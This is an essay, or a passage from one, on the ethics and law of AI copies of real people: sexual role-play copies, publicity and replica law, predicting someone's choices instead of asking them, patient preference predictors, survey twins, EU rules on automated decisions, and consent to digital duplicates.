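His best defence is to compare this with fantasy. Many people imagine telling off a former boss or have sexual thoughts about someone they know, and few would say that they wrong anyone as long as they keep it to themselves. In a 2020 article on pornographic deepfakes, the ethicist Carl Öhman used this comparison to pose what he called the pervert's dilemma. A person who makes such a video and never shows it to anyone seems to do much the same as someone who merely fantasises. Most people find the video wrong, but it is hard to explain why if the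 fantasy is permissible.

Öhman's solution is to judge the video as part of a wider practice. Nearly all pornographic deepfakes depict women, and he argues that the practice as a whole plays a part in degrading them, whereas a private fantasy does not. This is a good reason for society to oppose the practice, but it explains less well how the colleague wronged Ana, because women whom nobody has copied could make the same complaint. It would also do little to explain how a man is wronged when a former girlfriend makes a sexual copy of him.

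Ana herself has a complaint under the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter's 2021 account of deepfakes. De Ruiter considers deepfakes morally suspect but not always wrong, and judges them by whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She thinks the distinctive wrong is using digital data of someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She argues that people should have a moral right to protection against this because face and voice are so closely linked to identity.

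Ana would surely object to the role-play, so the colleague may still wrong her even though he deceives no one. But the model only writes, and de Ruiter's argument is about realistic images and sound. One could extend it to writing, since any chatbot would do for the role-play if the model's phrases didn't remind him of Ana. Someone who thinks written imitation is too far removed from a person's body to matter will resist this extension, and de Ruiter's reasons don't show whether they are right.

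The copy's inaccuracy can't be what makes it worse than a fantasy. A faithful model of Ana would refuse, so one that plays along is wrong about her on the point she would care about most, but a fantasy in which she plays along is wrong in the same way.

A more promising difference is what the copy is made from. A fantasy needs only memories, which the colleague can't help having, but the model needs messages that Ana sent so that a team could do its work. Turning them into sexual material goes far beyond any use she could have expected, and it wrongs her even if she never learns of it, just as the houseguest wrongs the owner of the diary. The complaint is stronger against someone who feeds an ex-partner's intimate messages to ex.skill. It is weakest against a fan who copies a film star from published interviews. That is closer to writing erotic fiction about a celebrity and keeping it private,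 which many people find distasteful but which is harder to call a wrong.

Healey's way of assessing rules supports the same distinction. If everyone were free to make sexual copies of people from their private messages, we would all have reason to wonder whether someone we had written to had made one of us. People could easily obey a ban on such copies, whereas nobody could obey a ban on fantasies. But shouting insults at a copy of a former colleague is much like shouting them at a photograph, and people have little reason to insist on a rule against it unless it makes the user more likely to mistreat the real person.

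Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that copies of partners and friends risk non-consensual simulation, excessive attachment and misuse of private chats. They recommend storing such copies locally and making them easy to delete. Local storage protects the messages from strangers, but it leaves the copy with the person the target is most likely to object to.

Lawmakers have rejected the comparison with fantasy in the case of images. In 2025 the UK Parliament made it an offence to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if the creator never shares it. The offence does not cover a text-only copy of Ana.

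### What publicity and replica laws protect

Angwin's lawsuit relies on the right of publicity, an American right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Schneider, in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, distinguishes it from copyright, which protects creative work from being copied. A company violates the right of publicity by using a person's identity commercially without consent, so Angwin can sue without showing that Grammarly copied any of her writing.

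New York's statute, which is more than a century old, forbids using a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. California has had a similar statute since 1971, and its courts have developed a broader right that protects a person's identity. In an article quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), Angwin complains that some states cover only advertising and some protect only celebrities, and she calls for a federal law.

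In 2023 a federal judge in California let a former reality television contestant pursue a claim based on these rights against the maker of Reface, an AI app that swaps faces in videos. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that the judge rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced the claim.

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, made recordings for people who turned out to work for the AI company Lovo. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), they had been told that the recordings were for internal and academic research. Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025), a federal judge in New York, dismissed part of the case but allowed their claims under the state's publicity law to proceed. That law protects voices as well as names, so giving the clones new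 names did not put them outside it.

Newer laws on digital replicas mostly strengthen protections for voices and faces. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 explicitly covers simulated voices. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would give everyone a right over highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or visual likeness. Angwin considers the bill too narrow. Its definition would not cover her own case, in which Expert Review produced written comments without imitating her face or voice.

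Her claim under existing law is plausible because Grammarly used her name. If it had trained a model on her articles and sold the same advice as coming from "a veteran investigative reporter", she couldn't rely on anything in New York's list. California's broader right might still help if readers could tell who the reporter was. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game-show board. The advertisement didn't use her name or face, but viewers could easily tell that it referred to her.

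That reasoning could protect a recognisable style but not judgment that nobody recognises. Kassis found that AI judges identified the experts much less often when a short request came with detailed material to work on. On the longer engineering tasks, they did hardly better than chance, naming the right expert for 25% to 31% of the answers based on mimeo's files. So the more a copy concentrates on doing someone's job, the less it may sound like them, which would weaken their claim. Publicity law therefore suits an influencer who sells their manner better than an office worker who is paid for their competence.

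Chinese law starts from different rights but has a similar gap. According to Wang Tianyu, copying a person's voice, image or even linguistic style may infringe their rights under the Civil Code if the public can recognise whose it is. Data protection law reaches further because it applies to the material that goes into the model. Employers may process staff data without consent only where human resources management requires it, and experts disagree about whether copying a former employee meets that test. Fu Jian, a lawyer quoted by City News Service, warns that training an AI on such records without proper consent could carry a prison sentence of up to seven years. Another legal scholar, cited by Chen, says people who have been copied can demand an apology and the destruction of the model.

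None of this settles who owns the skill itself. Qian and Yu argue that practical know-how falls outside both data protection law, which governs personal data, and intellectual property law, which covers works that somebody has created. Copying is also hard to prove, because a former employee no longer has access to the company's systems and usually has to infer it from what the model produces. Li Yao could recognise her own voice in an advertisement, but Ana would have no such clue if her manager removed her name and jokes from the model and kept only her way of checking an invoice.

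## Deciding by the model instead of asking the person

Ana has applied for a new job, and her manager has to write her a reference. The letter could present her as a leader, since she ran a team of six for two years, or as a specialist who is unusually good with difficult clients. The right choice depends on what kind of work she wants now. The manager could phone her, but asks the model instead. The model predicts that she would prefer the letter that presents her as a leader, and the manager sends that one.

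If Ana left because she was tired of managing people, the prediction is wrong and the letter may lose her the job. If the prediction is right, the letter is the one she would have chosen, and she can complain only that nobody asked her. Better models will make wrong letters rarer without removing that complaint.

### Who gets the wrong answers

Suppose a company uses models to settle such questions for 1,000 former employees. Nine hundred of them want typical things, and the models are right about 90% of these people. The other 100 are unusual, and the models are right about only 40% of them. That makes 810 + 40 = 850 correct answers, so the company can truthfully report an accuracy of 85%. But the models are wrong about 60 of the 100 unusual people and only 90 of the 900 typical ones.

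If the same people are unusual on every question, the models will repeatedly be wrong about them. Over ten questions, the models will give an average of one wrong answer for a typical person and six for an unusual person. Improving the models may not help unusual people. If accuracy for typical people rises to 95%, overall accuracy rises to 89.5%, but the models are still wrong about 60 of the unusual people.

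The company could phone only the people whose predicted answers have low confidence. This works if confidence is lower for unusual people, but, as we saw with personality tests, a model may predict an ordinary answer for an unusual person without any drop in confidence. Ana's work messages show two years of competent management but not how much she disliked it. Phoning everyone would not put unusual people at a disadvantage, because they know what they want about as well as anyone else does.

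### When the prediction is right

Suppose somebody has a perfect model of you and, while you are walking to the polling station, casts a ballot in your name, voting exactly as you would have. The count is unchanged, but they have plainly wronged you, because they made a decision that was yours to make. An election gives each voter that decision as well as collecting information about what people want.

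When the manager needs only a fact about Ana, such as her shoe size, a reliable guess is as good as her answer. But when a decision belongs to Ana, her answer both reports her preference and settles the matter. Hieronymi's distinction between predicting a choice and making it applies here. Ana may not have a preference until she thinks about the question. She might also ask who will read the letter, suggest a third version, or tell the manager not to send one, whereas the model only predicted which of the manager's two versions she would choose.

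How strong a person's complaint is about not being asked depends mainly on whose decision it was, how much was at stake, and how easily they could have been asked. People constantly make choices for each other without asking, as when friends buy presents or hosts plan dinners. Guests rarely feel wronged by the menu, because what to cook is the host's decision. The reference is a mixed case. The manager has to sign the letter and needn't write whatever Ana wants, but which career she pursues is up to her. She has a fair claim to a five-minute phone call, though a much weaker one than her claim to decide whether a surgeon operates on her.

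### Patients who cannot answer

The case for relying on a prediction is strongest when the person can no longer answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped one morning. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to go on living.

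In many countries, relatives deciding for a patient are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. According to Earp and colleagues, relatives' guesses about the factual question are only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. That is a little harsh, since a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler put relatives' overall accuracy at 68%. Even so, they are wrong about one time in three, and many find the responsibility very distressing.

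*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a computerised predictor of patients' preferences back to 2007 and credits the 2014 formal proposal to Rid and Wendler. They suggested asking a large sample of people about their backgrounds, attitudes and wishes in various medical situations, then using the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that doctors would then be treating a woman according to what similar women want, whatever her own values were.

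Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version. They would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Ideally, the patient would also have answered questions about treatment while still well, and relatives could add what they know. Developers could give medically relevant material more weight by training the model on it more times. The predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how strongly and how confidently, and how much say they would want their family to have. Relatives would treat the result as one piece of evidence and still make the decision.

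### How well the predictors work

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others built the first predictor of this general kind with machine learning, though not with a language model. TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes how they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They tried one model with demographic facts, one with data typical of health records, and one with richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than the people's own partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

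Starke and Jox had earlier published doubts about the personalised predictor, which makes their result more persuasive. But they tested only one yes-or-no question about a hypothetical emergency. If 60% of people want resuscitation, always predicting yes would be right 60% of the time, so tailoring predictions to the individual would add less than 11 points. The demographic model also beat the partners, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from knowing what people in general want.

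*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, an older model, on 50 artificial patients based on the answers of real people who had been through cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time, roughly as often as relatives do in other studies.

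Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are more optimistic. They cite the interview-based twins of Park and colleagues and write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% is normalised, so it can't be compared directly with the unnormalised 68% for relatives. The twins' unnormalised score is now 69.4%, and even that isn't directly comparable, because it comes from survey questions, not decisions about treatment.

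Nobody can check a prediction about S herself, but researchers can compare predictions with what healthy people say about illnesses they are asked to imagine, or with what patients said shortly before they lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues accept these limits and argue that they apply equally to relatives' predictions. As of April 2026, the team had not finished and formally tested a prototype of its own design. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted any preference predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal.

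### Objections to the patient predictor

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) poses a dilemma for the personalised predictor, or P4. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read that message, with its date and context, and the model is unnecessary. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing and present them in her voice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds a patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

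The dilemma is a good argument for showing the evidence, but it doesn't rule out prediction. Many remarks about risk, dependence or religion might each prove little but together point clearly in one direction, much as several weak signs made Ana's illness probable. A family may find it hard to weigh forty such remarks, but they can tell which ones were jokes. The predictor could help them most by citing the passages behind its answer. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing a 1990 email in which a man says he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The family could at least check that the email exists, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its prediction.

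Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that even when a prediction is correct, respecting someone's autonomy takes more than giving them the "right" treatment. As Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, if acting on presumed wishes respected an incapacitated patient's autonomy, it would also respect a competent patient's. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, assuming the patient would approve, without violating that patient's autonomy. In Annoni's view, a predictor could still be worthwhile because it honours the patient's identity and relieves the family.

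Earp and colleagues reply that what respect requires depends on what is possible. Patients who can decide have the final say, however well somebody else can predict their choice. When they no longer can, following the values they held is more respectful than ignoring them. This is a convincing answer about S, but only because S can't be asked. It counts against the manager, who could phone Ana and ask her.

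Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Some would want their husband to decide even if he is likely to get it wrong, and others would hate software reading their emails. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor in advance or restrict the data it uses. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. So for most patients, accuracy probably matters more than who makes the guess.

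The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the predictor should estimate what patients would choose or what fits their deepest values. Earp and colleagues favour values. They say that if a morbid fear of needles had always kept someone from accepting a drip, doctors shouldn't withhold one now. This seems humane, but it makes the predictor harder to test, because a mismatch with the patient's earlier answer no longer shows that the predictor was wrong. It also gives the predictor's designers some power to decide which of a patient's refusals to take seriously.

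The problem of unusual people also arises here, with higher stakes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain less about what marginalised patients want. The discussion section of *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, warns of weaker predictions for people whose wishes are atypical for their age or sex, or whom the training data represent poorly because of migration or culture. A daughter who knows that her father's faith forbids a treatment may have to argue against a high-confidence prediction that he would want it.

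She might lose that argument. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the predictor works as well as its supporters hope, families and doctors might have a moral or legal duty to follow it. Earp and colleagues answer that its use should be optional and that humans should remain responsible. But many relatives will prefer not to overrule a tool with a good record, because they will have to explain why they did.

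The best use of such a model may be to prompt people to decide for themselves while they are still able to. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested having it draft a person's advance directive, a document setting out which treatments they would accept, for the person to correct. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues tried something similar in workshops where 15 people trained an AI agent to represent them in future decisions about their care.

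### Twins in place of survey respondents

Companies and researchers would also like to question twins because real respondents cost money. They usually want to know about a group, so it may not matter if the twins are wrong about individuals. Wang and colleagues tested how many human answers twins can replace.

One method uses digital twins without treating their answers as human ones. The researcher surveys some real people, compares their answers with their twins' answers, and uses the differences to correct the twins' answers for everyone else. This removes the twins' average error, but it makes the final estimate more precise only if the twins also predict which people will give higher or lower answers than others. Even with unlimited twins, the method can reduce the estimate's variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between people's answers and their twins'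 answers.

The highest correlation in the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues reanalysed was 0.26. Its square is just under 0.07, so even an unlimited supply of twins would have helped only about as much as surveying 7% more people. Twins can replace the last tenth of a planned sample only if the correlation exceeds the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32, which none of the experiments reached. Using the twins without any correction would be worse. In an experiment on the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because you have already paid for it, the twins showed a large effect in the opposite direction from the real people.

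Wang and colleagues then tested the twins on how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a topic that should have suited the twins better. They used six language models, including GPT-5.4, and gave some of them fuller profiles. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people the researchers needed to survey. In the original study, members of each party thought the other side was about twice as hostile as it reported being, a mistake the researchers could discover only because they had asked both sides.

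It doesn't follow that anyone has a right to take part in a survey. If a drinks company tests a new label on digital twins, the people it would otherwise have paid miss out on a small fee, but the company had no obligation to invite them. Inaccurate twins would mainly harm the company itself, by misleading it.

People have a stronger claim when the survey is meant to give them a say. Suppose Ana's old company promises to consult its staff about new working hours, then surveys their twins instead. Even if the twins' average answer is right, the company has broken its promise. The staff have also lost the chance to hear each other's reasons, change their minds or propose hours that weren't on the form. A city council that replaced a public hearing with twins of its residents would wrong them in the same way, though it could reasonably use twins beforehand to find confusing questions.

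### Statistical evidence and individuals

People who object to decisions based on predictions often say that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. A ban on all generalising would be impossible to follow, since even a doctor who asks your age before prescribing a drug is generalising. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that the duty permits generalising but requires a form of respect for people's autonomy. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson explains that we should take due account of what we can learn about people from their self-defining choices.

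A person-specific model may meet this standard better than many managers do. A manager who assumes that a woman with small children won't want a demanding job ignores her choices, while a model of Ana contains years of them. But the model lacks her decision to stop managing people, a deeply self-defining choice that she made after her last message. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information we can reasonably get. On that view too, the manager should have phoned, because a short call would have supplied the most relevant fact.

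Lawyers and philosophers discuss a related puzzle about statistical evidence. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 bought tickets. If the organisers sue one spectator chosen at random, he is more likely than not to have sneaked in, which is normally enough to win a civil case. Yet hardly anyone thinks he should have to pay. Many people feel the same even if only 50 spectators bought tickets, though they would accept the word of an eyewitness who was right 95% of the time.

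In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference by what they called sensitivity, which is whether the evidence would probably have been different if the truth had been different. If this man had bought a ticket, the witness would probably have said something different, but the attendance figures would be the same. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that critics have made a similar objection to patient predictors based on statistics alone.

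A model of Ana is partly sensitive to what she is like. If she had been a worse manager, her messages would have been different, and the prediction might have been too. But nothing she has thought or done since leaving can affect the prediction unless somebody adds new data. If the manager phoned her instead, she could say that she had changed her mind last week.

But sensitivity doesn't always matter more than accuracy. If a statistical predictor were right about 90% of patients and their spouses were right about 68%, most patients would probably want the predictor, since a more sensitive method doesn't help them when its answer is wrong. The spectator's case is different because the court is holding him responsible for something he may not have done, and statistics alone are a poor basis for that, even when they are a good basis for deciding a patient's care.

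None of these accounts explains what was wrong with the stolen vote. The perfect model took account of all your choices and would have predicted a different vote if you had been about to cast one. The complaint is about who had the authority to decide, which better evidence can't settle.

### Automated decisions and predicted crimes in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

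Organisations could once easily avoid this rule by having one company produce a score and another formally make the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, it added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

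By the same reasoning, a manager who signs whatever the model produces may not count as a real human decision-maker. Ana would still have to show that the reference affected her significantly, which is plausible if she lost a job because of it. Hospitals might face a similar question if doctors routinely followed a patient predictor's output.

But the rule doesn't require anyone to ask Ana. A manager who thinks about the model's prediction for an hour and then agrees with it has made a human decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Even when it does apply, Ana may only be able to use her right to express her view after the decision, when she has to persuade someone to reverse it.

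The AI Act is stricter about crime, banning AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that authorities should judge people by their actual behaviour. It lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough on their own.

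The ban would cover a police model that analyzed a man's messages and predicted from his temperament that he would commit an assault. It would apply even if such predictions were usually right, because the man has not yet done anything and can still decide not to. But the word "solely" is open to dispute, since a police force could add one old arrest to the profile and say it no longer relied on personality alone.

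The AI Act's ban also covers only predictions about crime. If an employer rejects Ana because a model predicts that she will resign within a year, she too is penalized for a choice she hasn't made. But neither the ban nor Article 22 requires the employer to ask about her plans first, as long as a human genuinely makes the final decision.

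## What consent can and cannot permit

Before the company builds an AI model of Ana from her work messages, the manager could call her and ask whether she minds. Suppose she says it sounds fun and agrees. She can no longer object that nobody asked her. But the same model could answer routine questions, help the manager rehearse a dispute with her, or end up with another firm if the company is sold. Her casual agreement probably doesn't cover all of this.

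Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A dentist may pull the tooth you agreed to have pulled, but not the one beside it. Consent is generally valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to, agree freely, are competent to decide, and agree to something reasonably definite. These conditions are harder to meet for a model of a specific person because nobody knows in advance everything that people will do with it.

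### Agreeing to something open-ended

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that informed consent to a digital duplicate requires knowing that someone is copying you, who is doing it, and why. They would also let you try the duplicate before anyone else does and veto it. Ana would probably learn more from ten minutes with the model than from a consent form. She might discover, for instance, that people could use it to guess she was ill.

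A trial only shows what the model does today, though. Packages like those made with colleague.skill are instructions for a general AI agent, so the company can switch to a better agent and get a more capable model of Ana without changing the file she approved. The interview-based models of Park and colleagues have already changed in this way. The data can change too. *Digital Twins in Personalized Medicine* points out that medical twins often take in new sources of data long after the patient consented to the twin, which raises the question of whether every new version needs fresh consent.

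Small doubts about scope also add up. If Ana agrees to "any business use", the company might find 40 uses over the years, each with a 2% chance that she would have refused it. If the chances are independent, the probability that she would have refused at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The voice actors in the Lovo case found their voices used in ways they would have refused, and *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) reports that synthetic voices of actors who had agreed only to specific projects have also appeared in political messages.

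One remedy is to make consent expire. *Digital Twins in Translational Research and Health Care* asks whether permission to use health data should have an expiry date, as prescriptions do, so that people have to reconsider it given what the technology can do by then. This would suit Ana well, because the company would have to call her again after two years, and by then she would know whether the model had caused her any trouble.

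Ana is competent to decide, but some patients are not, or not always. *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry* notes that continuous monitoring may matter most during the episodes when a patient is least able to decide about it. It suggests advance directives, together with detailed consent that patients can change or withdraw at any time. These two proposals can conflict. A man with bipolar disorder might ask his doctors, while he is well, to keep the model running through his next manic episode, and then demand during the episode that they delete it. The doctors can reasonably wait until he recovers, because deletion is irreversible. A consent form cannot settle whether they may keep monitoring him over his objection, because that is a question about compulsory treatment.

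### Collecting, building, using and passing on

A company that models Ana collects her messages, builds a model from them, uses it, and may later pass it on to others. Agreeing to one of these steps doesn't commit her to the next.

Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, distinguishes the first two steps: "Permission to know is not permission to instantiate." In the paper's example, from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an engineer named Geordi La Forge has legitimate access to the technical records of Leah Brahms, a colleague he has never met. He asks the ship's computer to simulate her so that she can help him with an engine problem, and he becomes attached to the simulation. When the real Brahms later visits the ship and finds the program, she is furious. La Forge's right to read her work didn't entitle him to a version of her that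 responded to his affection.

Similarly, Ana knew that the company kept her messages. But even the Inference Principle, which permits any inference from legitimately obtained information, would only permit the manager to draw conclusions from them, not to use a model that writes new sentences in her style.

Out of curiosity, Ana might agree to have a model of her built and still want a say over each use. She could welcome its use for answering questions about invoices but refuse to let anyone consult it in dealings with her. Similarly, Bonagiri and colleagues describe a clinic that tests interventions on a model of a patient, Diego, before trying them on him. He could accept that as a safety check but still object if the results replaced his own part in the discussion. Passing on Ana's model needs separate permission because it changes whom she has to trust. She knows her manager but may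 never have heard of the buyer.

If the company asked Ana to approve every question anyone typed, she would soon approve them all without reading them, as people do with cookie notices. Asking once for each kind of use seems about right, provided the company treats any kind she hasn't agreed to as refused.

Software can apply such limits if it has a record of them and a clear rule. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) treats consent as a set of conditions that stay attached to every later use of someone's likeness. Ren proposes five controls to enforce these conditions and tested three of them, scope, withdrawal and provenance (where an image came from), on five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the tests, a fictional company asked to use Ren's portrait in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement, and each request came with a licence record. Some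 records granted permission, some granted it only for the other purpose, and some showed that Ren had withdrawn it. When the prompt stated that only a current authorisation for the stated purpose counted, the systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main test and none of 540 requests without valid authorisation. When the prompt stated no rule, they complied with 12 of 75 unauthorised requests.

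When the company had no licence, the systems wrongly allowed 5 of 30 requests that included a record of where the image came from, and none of the 29 that didn't. When the record also named the company as the file's copyright holder, they allowed 8 of 30. All 13 mistakes involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren. Apparently the systems sometimes treated a synthetic picture of a real person as if it needed nobody's permission. Ren was the only subject and the study used only pictures, so the rates may be quite different for models of how someone writes or decides.

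### Two frameworks applied to Ana

Danaher and Nyholm's minimally viable permissibility principle, from 2024, is an attempt at a standard that people with very different moral views could accept. According to it, creating and using a digital duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some minimal positive value;
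- people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the harms and risks;
- there is no reason to think that the situation requires the real person's presence.

The fifth condition rules out sending a duplicate to listen to your spouse every evening. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that the fourth is the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and difficult to destroy.

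The five conditions are meant to be sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, not necessary, so a duplicate that fails one might still be permissible for some other reason. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, read the principle more strictly and conclude that people should avoid making duplicates that fail. This is a much stronger claim, that nobody may ever duplicate a person without consent, and it needs its own argument. They also report an objection from Miyahara and Shimizu, who think the principle overlooks the loss of value when companies clone rare talents. If Ana agrees to a copy of herself, the copy can make a colleague's similar skills worth less, though the colleague never consented.

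A larger group, including Nyholm, has since proposed a two-tier framework, which came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025 (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Deepfakes*). The version published in July 2026, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, bases the assessment of a duplicate on harm and proportionality (roughly, whether the risks are acceptable given its purpose). Four values support this assessment: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Their relative weight can vary between fields such as medicine, education and entertainment, because the group regards duplicates as tools for particular contexts rather than a general-purpose technology.

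The model that Ana's manager built in secret fails Danaher and Nyholm's first condition, so their principle doesn't permit any use of it. The two-tier framework distinguishes between the uses. Rehearsing the bonus dispute puts €1,800 of Ana's money at risk to save the company the same amount, which hardly seems proportionate. A copy that answers questions about invoices, without her name on it, does her little harm and is somewhat useful. It might be permissible even though nobody asked her, if permission to use someone's information matters less in an office than in a hospital. The unopened file does the least harm, but it serves no purpose that could justify even a small risk.

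A firm requirement of consent is harder to evade than a test that weighs harm against benefit, because the person doing the weighing is often the one who wants the model. Ana's manager, for example, would probably judge the benefits to be large. Weighing works better where consent is impossible to get or absurd to require, as when police negotiators want to practise on a model of a kidnapper.

### Messages that belong to two people

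Ana's messages are one side of many conversations. A colleague, Ben, once told her in a chat that his marriage was ending. A model built from that chat might repeat this, and Ana's permission can't cover that. Even if Ben's messages are deleted, the model could still reveal his news if one of Ana's reads "so sorry about you and Carla".

If everyone in a conversation had a veto, one person could stop Ana from modelling even herself. But if one person's permission were enough, a man could use his messages with a former girlfriend to copy her without her consent. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, discusses such an "ex-bot" and the former partner's unclear legal recourse. The GDPR probably wouldn't help her if he kept the bot to himself, because it doesn't apply to purely personal activities.

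The girlfriend should decide whether the bot exists, because it is a model of her. The man can reread the messages she sent him, but having received them doesn't entitle him to generate more. Ben's claim is narrower because Ana's model isn't a model of him. He only needs to know that it won't repeat his secrets. The company could remove private conversations before building the model and let people like Ben ask for further removals.

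Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, suggest a similar arrangement for AI versions of the dead. People with a stake could ask for notice, a review, a correction or the removal of particular material, but would not each have a veto. Their simplest example is a dog that two people looked after. One of them uploads shared photographs and has software write messages in the dog's voice. The other likes the photographs but not the messages. None of the 17 pet memorial services that Shi and DiFranzo examined explained how it would handle such a disagreement.

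Fenwick and Jurcys would instead give each person "dominion" over the data that make up their digital identity, including rights over the use, transfer and deletion of any twin. This gives a clear answer when a company claims to own a model of Ana, but not when the data are her chat with Ben, since both of them would have dominion over it.

### When refusing is difficult

If the manager had asked for Ana's consent a month before her contract came up for renewal, she might have agreed just to avoid seeming difficult, even if nobody threatened her. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and the EU's data protection authorities think employers should rarely rely on it. Leaving the company does not remove all of the pressure to agree, because Ana still wants her bonus and a reference.

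Colleagues can add to the pressure without meaning to. If nine members of a team of ten agree, the tenth stands out, even if the manager sincerely promised that everyone was free to refuse.

An employer can reduce the pressure by having someone outside management collect the answers, by paying for the model separately from the salary, or by negotiating terms with a union. A California law that took effect in 2025 encourages union negotiation. It covers contract clauses that let someone use a digital replica of a person's voice or likeness for work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law wouldn't cover a written copy of Ana, but the same test would be sensible there.

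Employees may still be able to consent. The former employee in Shandong seems to have been content with his copy, and it would be condescending to tell him that he couldn't really have agreed to it.

### Where nobody asks permission

Biographers, reporters and satirists portray people in detail without their consent, and often against their wishes. If a reporter needed the mayor's permission to describe how he awards contracts, a corrupt mayor would refuse. Tennis players study their next opponent's serve without asking. So consent can't be a general requirement for modelling someone, unless using software to do it makes consent necessary.

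Each of these practices has its own justification. The public needs to know how the mayor behaves, a satirist's audience doesn't mistake the jokes for the victim's own words, and tennis players enter a contest in which everyone studies everyone else. None of these defences covers the bonus rehearsal by Ana's manager, which serves no public interest and isn't part of a contest Ana entered. The examples show that a good enough reason can replace consent, but the manager still has to give one.

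Young takes a similar position, proposing a presumptive right not to be simulated that satire, research, medical training or another strong reason can outweigh. A person's claim is stronger when the simulation is closely tied to them, lasts a long time, spreads widely or gives its user power over them. It is weak when someone simulates a person, talks to the simulation once in private and deletes it, and the person never finds out. Young thinks that even this may slightly infringe the person's authority over their own identity. If the manager does this to Ana, the rule against secret models held by people in power supports Young's view. That view is harder to accept when a stranger simulates a novelist from her published interviews, because she gave them to the public and the stranger has no power over her.

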